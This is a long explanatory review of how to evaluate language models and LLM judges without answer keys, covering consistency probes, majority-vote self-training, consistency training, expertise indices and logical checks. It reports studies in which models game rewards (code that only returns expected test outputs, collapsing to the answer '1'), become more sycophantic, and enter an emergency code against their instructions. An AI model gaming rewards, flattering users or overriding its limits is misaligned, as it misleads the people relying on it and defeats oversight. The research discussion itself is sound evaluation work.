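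For each question, such as whether cats are mammals, CCS builds one text that answers yes ($x^+$) and one that answers no ($x^-$). It subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises the average over all $n$ questions of two terms:

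$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \left[ p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-)) \right]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \right).$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to 0. The second term alone would allow both probabilities to be 0. A probe that gives the "yes" text 0.9 and the "no" text 0.2 has a loss of $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$.

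The formula doesn't use correct answers or determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on each test. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS got 71.2% of questions right, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained with the correct answers. Burns and colleagues argued that CCS finds truth because few other features of a model's activations would be consistent in this way.

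Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Take any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example according to whether it has an even number of letters. Let the probe output $h$ for the "yes" text and $1 - h$ for the "no" text. The two terms of the loss are then

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0,$$

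because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is 0. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters. Deterministic rules have perfect permutation consistency for much the same reason, whatever they compute.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved that for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. The new probe replaces both of the original's probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$ on each question where the original's answer differs from the chosen one. This changes the sign of the bracket in the first term, but the bracket is squared, so the term stays the same. The second term also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does in the corrected version of the loss that they use.

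These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple function of real activations can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on movie reviews, using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values, the probe instead learned to tell the two words apart perfectly.

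In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a fictional expert reviewer, again assigned at random, and the probes mostly predicted the expert's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The activations still contained the sentiment, because a probe trained with labels could read it off. (A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.)

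Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, regardless of whether the probabilities add up to 1. The two methods gave similar answers. CCS may therefore have done well on ordinary datasets mainly because truth was a prominent feature of them, with the consistency loss contributing only a little.

### Have later methods solved this?

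Researchers have since tried to remove the distracting features or to require more than consistency under negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, which weakens any feature that separates the groups. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. For small training sets, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct ones.

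The second method also has a limit, which its developers demonstrated. They built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. The method did no better than random guessing. The logical relationships between the labels could not reveal that the evaluator's standard for a good poem differed from the model's.

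Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on harder data. In one test, a model had to tell right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers randomly chose one solution in each pair and gave it extra punctuation, a different tense or the approval of a character in the prompt. The more prominent the added feature was, the more performance fell. In another test, most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

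Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes and adding labelled examples from an easy task. Both helped in some cases, but no method reliably did well. So the theorem still holds, and these methods work when the concept the evaluator wants is also the most prominent one in the model. An evaluator without reference answers would find it hard to check whether it is.

### Rewarding the majority answer

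CCS trains a probe, but developers can also train the language model itself to agree with its own majority answer. This can raise accuracy at first. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question on 40% of trials and two wrong answers on 35% and 25%. On a second question, it gives the right answer on 30% of trials and two wrong answers on 45% and 25%. If training rewards every answer that matches the majority, it will push the model towards always answering the first question correctly and the second incorrectly. The model's accuracy across the two questions then rises from 35% to 50%, while its agreement rises from 0.35 to 1.

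Majority voting would have given the same 50% without any training. To do better, the model has to learn something from one question that helps it answer another.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialist mathematics model. At each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to its problem and 0 otherwise. They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 problems from past AIME competitions, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. They measured accuracy on competition problems that were not in the training data.

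Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak, whichever set the model trained on. With MATH and AIME, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. With DAPO, accuracy initially rose as fast as with correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. Its agreement was then perfect, but its excess would have been zero, because its answers no longer depended on the problem. The model also collapsed on MATH when trained for more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was stable on MATH but also collapsed on DAPO.

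A model can gain more reward by switching to a fixed answer on hard problems, where its samples agree less. If its most common answer to a problem makes up only 20% of its samples, its average reward is 0.2, and always answering "1" would raise that reward to 1. If the most common answer makes up 90% of the samples, a fixed answer can add only 0.1. This fits the earlier collapse on DAPO.

Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without any collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same 30 AIME 2024 problems. The majority share rose much faster when they rewarded the majority answer than when they rewarded the correct one, and it soon reached its limit. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time, after roughly 125 steps. The table gives their results for this test and two easier ones. The last column, calculated from the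 others, is the fraction of the possible gain that the majority reward achieved.

| Test | Before training | Majority reward | Correct answers | Part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% | 26% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% | 39% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 67% |

The column for correct answers is an upper bound, because those models trained on the test's own answers. But the majority reward nearly tripled accuracy on AIME 2024 without using any answers, so the gains are real. They are largest, relative to what was possible, on the test where the model started with the highest accuracy.

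Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on AIME 2024. They suggest that with so few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each, so every sample earns the same reward. Since training works by comparing samples, it then stops changing the model, and any wrong answers remain.

### Which behaviours does consistency training strengthen?

A model that answers 1 to everything is at least easy to notice. It would be harder to notice that training had made an existing fault more stable. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, looked for this by first giving models a known fault and then training them for consistency. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four faults:

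- sycophancy, where the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors
- reward hacking, where it exploits flaws in the scoring of a task, for example by writing code that only returns the results the tests expect
- emergent misalignment, where training on risky financial advice leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions
- spurious correlation, where it treats any restaurant review that mentions "ambiance" as positive.

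In five of the seven training methods, the model produces its own training examples. Depending on the method, it picks its most probable answer out of three (self-confidence), keeps only answers that agree across formats (multi-view), revises its first draft (self-refinement), grades its own answer (self-rewarding), or has a separate model pick the best of three answers produced in different ways (diverse decoding). The other two methods train the model to respond to a prompt that contains a misleading cue as it would without the cue. Bias-augmented training compares the model's outputs, and activation training compares its activations. Only the multi-view method and these last two enforce agreement between versions of a prompt, the kind of consistency evaluators measure by rewording prompts.

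The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often each fault occurred, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. Before consistency training, the average rates were 76% for reward hacking, 18% for emergent misalignment, 40% for spurious correlation and 78% for sycophancy.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
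| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Bias-augmented training | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Activation training | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Control: one answer, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

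Reward hacking became less common with every method, and sycophancy became more common with all but one. Individual runs varied a lot, so Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which each fault decreased. Across all methods, sycophancy decreased in only 25% of runs, compared with 63% for reward hacking, 72% for emergent misalignment and 50% for spurious correlation.

One suggested explanation is that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic answers all followed one template of agreement and praise, whereas the models hacked rewards in many different ways. But reward hacking also decreased in the control, where the model trained on a single answer of its own to each prompt, and it decreased more than with three of the consistency methods. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own text, whether or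 not that text is consistent. Sycophancy barely changed in the control, so selecting and revising answers is a more likely cause of its increase with the consistency methods, although the control also generated answers less randomly than most of those methods did.

The two methods with the largest effects may have damaged the models' general abilities. In one set of results, models trained with them average only 26% and 28% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing would score 25%, compared with about 52% for the other five methods. A model that has lost most of its abilities may also have lost the ability to exploit a scoring rule. In another breakdown in the same paper, the other five methods also have much lower scores, so it isn't clear how much damage each method did.

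The effect of training also depends on the starting model. Among the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the five methods that generate examples raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version but barely changed it (−0.2) in the version trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani note that in earlier work with ordinary models, training them to ignore misleading cues reinforced good behaviour because their answers without the cue were mostly not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's own models were sycophantic from the start, so training copied the sycophancy from one version of the prompt to the other.

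At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, whereas it had decreased in 58% of comparable runs with smaller models. Emergent misalignment decreased in all ten runs, by 22 points, and spurious correlation decreased in nine, by 25.5 points on average. Sycophancy still increased, by 8 points on average. Larger models may hack rewards more uniformly, which would make the fault more stable. But the ten runs for each fault come from only two models, with one run per method, so they show little more than that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

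### Keeping the early gains

A developer who wants the gains in accuracy without the collapse has several options, the simplest of which is to stop training early. Most of the evidence for these options comes from Shafayat and colleagues, who set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its peak then. This requires reference answers, though not many. For philosophical critiques, 174 expert ratings at 5 to 15 minutes each would take 15 to 44 hours, and noisy ratings would locate the peak less precisely than correct answers to mathematics problems do.

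Developers can detect some warning signs without reference answers. On DAPO, the collapse coincided with a sudden jump in agreement and in how far the model's output had drifted from the original model's. A developer could stop training when such a jump occurs, but a model that gradually converges on a stable shortcut might never produce one.

Another option is to collect the original model's majority answers once, before training, and reward the model for matching them. The model then can't increase its reward by switching to answers that are easier to agree on. In the experiment, training was much more stable and accuracy was similar. This method needs no reference answers, but the original model's majority answers must be right often enough, because every mistake in them remains a training target.

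Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO. In one version, they judged how easy a problem was by how often the original model's answers to it agreed. The model did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and it did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. They expect that it could still collapse with more training. Selecting problems this way assumes that high agreement means a problem is easy, so it would also select problems on which the model makes the same mistake every time.

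Yang and colleagues gave less weight to problems on which the model's samples contained very few different answers, and used a more careful voting method. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 22.1% to at most 23.5%, a gain of less than half a problem. Their method also needs no reference answers, but it can't distinguish problems on which the model settled on an answer too early from problems it has solved.

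Correcting the score could remove the incentive to give every item the same answer. If a developer trained a judge on Oesterheld's variance-corrected inconsistency score, the judge would no longer gain by giving every critique the same mark, though it would gain by giving extreme marks. Rewarding excess instead of agreement would have a similar effect in mathematics, where many problems can have the same answer. Both corrections require many items with a shared scale or a shared set of answers. Neither would stop a judge from marking critiques by length, because length varies between critiques.

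## Tests for tasks where no ideal chooser can be computed

Huynh could expose consistent but unhelpful choosers in the signalling task by computing the best possible choice. Nobody can compute the best choice for a philosophical critique, a bail decision or a forecast about 2040. But evaluators can still apply weaker tests that rule out some of the incompetent choosers that would pass on consistency alone.

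### Rewarding judges who tell cases apart

Psychologists faced this problem with human professionals. No answer key exists for the grade an instructor gives or the sentence a magistrate imposes. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that experts must at least do two things. They must discriminate, which means responding differently to different cases, and they must treat similar cases alike. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines the two in a ratio. If a judge marks each of $N$ cases $r$ times, $x_{ij}$ is the $j$th mark for case $i$, $\bar{x}_i$ is the average mark for that case and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the marks, then

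$$\text{CWS} = \frac{r \sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2 / (N-1)}{\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)^2 / \left(N(r-1)\right)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the marks vary between cases, and the denominator how much they vary between repeats of one case. With many cases, a judge that marks at random has an index of about 1. (Oesterheld's normalised inconsistency score compares similar quantities, but with inconsistency on top.)

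In this invented example, two judges each score four critiques twice, on a scale from 0 to 10. One scores the critiques' reasoning, with a little noise, and the other scores their length.

| Critique | Actual strength | Marks for reasoning | Marks for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 3 | 8, 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3, 5 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5, 7 | 6, 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7, 9 | 4, 5 |

The numerator is $2 \times (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/3 \approx 13.3$ for both judges. The denominator is 2 for the judge of reasoning and 0.5 for the judge of length, so their indices are 6.7 and 26.7. The length judge's index is four times as high, although its average marks correlate at −0.4 with the strength of the critiques. A program that counted words would give the same marks on every repeat, so its denominator would be zero and its index infinite.

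Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer whose reasoning is consistent, and perhaps eloquent, but unrelated to performance. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009), a later paper on the index, calls a high CWS necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well, and warns that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can score high without being competent. It recommends measuring the aspect of behaviour that matters most, which takes knowledge of the field. In studies of simulated air traffic control, for example, researchers eventually settled on the time aircraft take to pass through a sector.

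The same paper reports tests of the index on two tasks with known answers. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the rank correlation between CWS and accuracy was 0.46. Among 12 experienced golfers putting at a target, it was 0.68, although the index doesn't use the target's location. Accuracy correlated even more strongly, at 0.89, with how close each golfer came to the group's average shots. These results are encouraging, but the students and golfers were all trying to be accurate and knew nothing about the index. A developer who selects or trains models for a high CWS could easily end up with the word counter.

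### Change where it matters

The CWS index rises with any difference in judgments between cases, whether or not that difference ought to matter. An evaluator who knows which differences ought to matter can apply a stricter test, as Chen and colleagues did with their edits for LLM judges. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) applies this idea to moral dilemmas, where people disagree about the right decision but can agree that it shouldn't depend on punctuation.

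In one of the three scenarios, a model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, the model decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it decides whether to answer a question about data policies directly or only link to the policy. Each scenario has five wordings and five levels of a quantity such as the damage from the leak, which ranges from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. The model decides 100 times for each combination of wording and level.

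Libert and colleagues also wrote versions that resolve the dilemma. For example, the manager may approve the code, or the danger may disappear, so that everyone involved prefers one option and the rules permit it. Half of these versions favour acting and half favour not acting.

They score four properties. Let $\bar{p}_j$ be how often the model acts at level $j$, averaged over the wordings.

- Stability ($S$) is 1 if all wordings of a level lead to the same rate of acting, and falls towards 0 as the rates spread apart. The formula subtracts the spread expected from sampling.
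- Monotonicity ($M$) is the net change in $\bar{p}_j$ from the lowest level to the highest, divided by the total movement along the way. If the rates are 10%, 30%, 70%, 60% and 90%, the net change is 80 points and the total movement 100, so $M$ is 0.8 before a correction for noise. A model that never changes its rate scores 1.
- Decisiveness is $D = 1 - \frac{4}{5} \sum_j \bar{p}_j (1 - \bar{p}_j)$. It is 1 if the model always or never acts at each level, and 0 if it acts half the time.
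- Pareto viability is $P = 2c - 1$, where $c$ is the fraction of resolved cases in which the model picks the option that everyone prefers.

The overall score is their geometric mean,

$$C = \left(S \times M \times D \times \max(0, P)\right)^{1/4},$$

which is 0 if any of the four is 0. This eliminates two choosers that do well on many consistency scores. One that acts at random has $D = 0$. One that always acts is right in exactly half of the resolved cases, so it has $P = 0$.

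Averaged over the three scenarios, nine models scored between 0.53 (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) and 0.75 (Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot AI). Libert and colleagues present these scores as a demonstration of the method, since three scenarios are too few to rank models. Still, for eight of the nine models, changing the wording shifted how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points at some level of at least one scenario. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest shift was 99 points.

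A high score is harder to interpret. On the question about data policies, Sonnet disclosed the details at nearly every opportunity, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction to withhold them 85% to 90% of the time, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. The score is meant to be neutral between defensible policies, so similar scores are expected here. But Sonnet's $P$ was only 0.43, which means it chose wrongly in more than a quarter of the cases that had an agreed answer. It still reached 0.81 because the other three components were close to 1, and $0.43^{1/4} \approx 0.81$.

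A model with a terrible policy can still get a perfect score. Suppose a model stops small leaks, lets large ones run, ignores the wording, and does whatever everyone prefers in the resolved cases. Its $S$, $D$ and $P$ are all 1, and so is its $M$, because the formula accepts movement in either direction. A model could also ignore the damage completely. On the chemical spill, several of the smaller models went along with the engineer however high the stakes were, and handled the resolved cases correctly. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on this scenario. Libert and colleagues consider such scores legitimate, but they advise against using $C$ as a reward and warn that training for it might push models towards rigid rules with explicit exceptions.

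### Checking the logic between answers

Some tasks have stricter rules about how answers should relate to each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for relations that the correct answers must satisfy, whatever those answers are. If a model's answers break such a relation, at least one of them is wrong, although the evaluator can't tell which.

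They applied this to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When Leela searched eight times as many continuations, which makes it stronger, these failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But among engines of different designs, the stronger player wasn't necessarily more consistent.

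For forecasts, the relations come from the rules of probability. The table gives the percentage of tests in which two OpenAI models from 2023 broke a relation by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the question leaves the probability unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
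| Monotonicity | A world record can't get worse over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Newer models probably do better on the simple checks, but a model that improves on one check may not improve on the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together, its failure rate fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrasing.

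A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 50% passes the checks on negation, paraphrasing and Bayes' rule. A question with three mutually exclusive outcomes would catch this forecaster, because the probabilities would add up to 150%. But no number of further consistency checks would catch someone who is certain that world trade will end in 2030 and derives every other forecast from that belief without making a logical mistake.

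Legal decisions show the same limit. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, then asked again with their criminal records made better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one, which no theory of justice is likely to defend. The researchers suggest that such failures were fairly rare because the records contained only a few facts, so the model could apply a simple rule, and they point out that a simple rule needn't be legally correct. Refusing bail to everyone, for example, would produce no failures on this test.

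### Does a judge's logic track its accuracy?

Sage, the annotation-free test of LLM judges from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, uses similar relations. For each of 650 questions, a judge compares six answers in all 15 pairs and in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. One score is the fraction of pairs on which the verdict fails to reverse when the answers swap places. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. For instance, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, both verdicts on one of those pairs must change before any ranking fits.

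The second score sets a minimum for the judge's errors, provided that the correct verdicts form a ranking. Correcting every error would produce that ranking, so the judge must have made at least as many errors as the smallest number of changes that produces any ranking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 judges, averaged 1.09 on this score when six models of very different ability wrote the answers, so at least 3.6% of its verdicts were wrong. When a single model wrote all six answers, Gemini averaged 4.08, which raises the minimum to 13.6%.

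The true error rate can be much higher. A judge that always prefers the longer answer produces a perfect ranking and scores 0 on both measures, even if every longer answer is worse. In practice, requiring a ranking also added little to the swap test. Each pair that fails the swap needs at least one change, and these changes make up about 90% or more of the second score for all 13 judges.

Across the 13 judges, Sage's two scores also correlated with error rates on tests that have reference answers. The first score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with error rates on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially attractive, and 0.89 with error rates on questions from RewardBench 2. For the second score, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.88. The LLMBar result is more reassuring because a judge that followed surface features should do badly there. The more consistent of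 these judges apparently don't owe their consistency mainly to such features.

But with only 13 judges, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.80 is roughly 0.45 to 0.94. The judges also range from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so general capability could explain much of the correlation, as it could in Oesterheld's comparison. None of these judges had been chosen or trained for their Sage scores, and the correlation might not hold for judges that were. For example, having the judge write a rubric for each question and apply it to every pair reduced failures on the swap by 16.1%. A rubric that said "prefer the longer answer" might reduce them further without improving the judge's decisions.

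### Borrowing an ideal from a parallel task

An evaluator who can't compute an ideal chooser for the task of interest may be able to build a similar task that has one, though the new task is usually more artificial. For example, researchers have tested language models on Codenames, a party game in which players communicate with one-word clues of their own choice. Huynh considers this more realistic than choosing from a fixed menu, but notes that nobody can calculate the best clue without a list of all the possible ones, which nobody can make.

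A parallel task for rating critiques could use arguments about probability. Suppose a text claims that a patient who tested positive for a disease has a 90% chance of having it. It assumes that half of the people tested are ill and that the test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. One critique points out that only a tenth of the people tested are ill. Another points out that the test is positive for 20% of healthy people. The case notes, which the judge also sees, confirm both corrections. Taken separately, they change the patient's probability to

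$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 82\%.$$

The first critique is stronger because it lowers the probability by 40 percentage points, compared with 8 for the second. The format is the same as for philosophical critiques, but a program can compute the right choice.

One clear case is enough to support Huynh's general warning about consistency scores, so the warning extends easily to tasks where no ideal chooser can be computed. But an evaluator who concludes that a model will judge philosophy well because it does well on the medical cases must assume that it uses the same skill for both. A model that calculates when it sees numbers and otherwise rewards fluent prose would pass the medical cases and fail at judging philosophy.

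Existing results give reason to doubt that assumption. Libert and colleagues used three scenarios with the same format, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical spill and 0.21 on the data policy question. Similarly, Huynh's models responded consistently to the sizes of objects but not to three other properties.

The assumption would be easier to test with several parallel tasks that differ in content. An evaluator could check whether the models that do best on some of the tasks also do best on the others. If they don't, there is little reason to expect their ranking to hold for philosophy. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) examines a related hypothesis about human experts, that differences in their performance are due to chance and don't persist. It uses data from 49 studies and randomly scrambles the panels of experts to find out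 what scores the hypothesis predicts.

### Validating a judge of critiques

Suppose an evaluator wants a model to decide which of two critiques of a philosophical text is stronger. The evaluator first has to define "stronger", for example as how much a critique, where it is correct, reduces the support that the text gives its conclusion. The equivalent in the medical cases is the fall in the patient's probability.

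Next, the evaluator lists rules that the model might be following instead. It might pick the longer critique, the more confident one, the one that names a fallacy, or the one shown first. The test covers only the rules on this list, so it helps to ask several people for suggestions.

The evaluator then needs pairs on which these rules give the wrong answer, just as Huynh needed conflict items. If the stronger critique were the longer one in 80% of pairs, the length rule would score 80%, and if it were always the shorter one, a rule that picks the shorter critique would score 100%. The longer critique should therefore be the stronger one in exactly half of the pairs, as should the more confident critique and the one that names a fallacy. Length is easy to balance in the medical cases, because a writer can pad either critique without changing the numbers. The evaluator can control for position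 by showing every pair in both orders.

Before testing the model, the evaluator runs every listed rule, a random chooser and the ideal chooser through the complete scoring program. The ideal chooser should score 100%, the listed rules 50% and the random chooser about 50%. This step can change what a result means. An earlier version of Huynh's analysis emphasised that the models' posterior scores lay outside the range between the fit-maximising and posterior-maximising choosers. That was true, but it was also true of the random chooser. With the two choosers placed at 0 and 1 respectively, the random chooser is at −0.75, further outside the range than 20 of the 21 cells.

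It can also show that a measure is badly scaled. The follow-up study used another measure that put the two maximising choosers at 0 and 1, but the options that neither would pick had a median of −3.33. Huynh calculated that 15.2% of the possible switches between options would move the score by more than 10, which is over ten times the change that the study was designed to detect.

The evaluator also has to fix the pass mark and the number of pairs in advance. The pass mark should apply separately to the pairs on which each listed rule is wrong, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on one of those rules. For example, a model that is right on 92% of pairs when the longer critique is stronger, and on 52% when it is weaker, has an overall accuracy of 72% but depends heavily on length.

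Suppose the evaluator requires the 95% interval for accuracy on those pairs to lie entirely above 60%, and expects a competent judge to be right 70% of the time. To give such a judge an 80% chance of passing, the number of pairs must be about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 165.$$

The length rule is wrong on half of all pairs, so the test needs about 330 pairs in total. The same pairs can be used to test the other content rules, but the chance of passing on all of them at once is below 80%. If a competent judge would be right only 65% of the time, the evaluator needs, for each rule, more than 700 pairs on which that rule is wrong.

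Setting the number of pairs beforehand stops the evaluator from adding more until the result looks good, but it doesn't ensure that enough suitable pairs turn up. Huynh's follow-up had a preregistered benchmark of 400 items but ended up with 108. Huynh decided against drawing a larger set because choosing its size required a quantity that nobody could observe before the run.

The evaluator then tests the model on the medical cases. If it fails, it probably shouldn't judge philosophical critiques either, unless its only weakness is arithmetic. If it passes, the evaluator can repeat the test on other parallel tasks, such as critiques of solutions to logic puzzles, and then turn to philosophy. No ideal chooser is available for philosophy, but a program can still apply most of the rival rules, such as choosing the longer critique. The evaluator can also pad one critique without changing its argument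 and count how often the model changes its choice. If it rarely does, the model probably isn't judging by length, though it could still hold a mistaken view of philosophical argument that the parallel tasks don't test.
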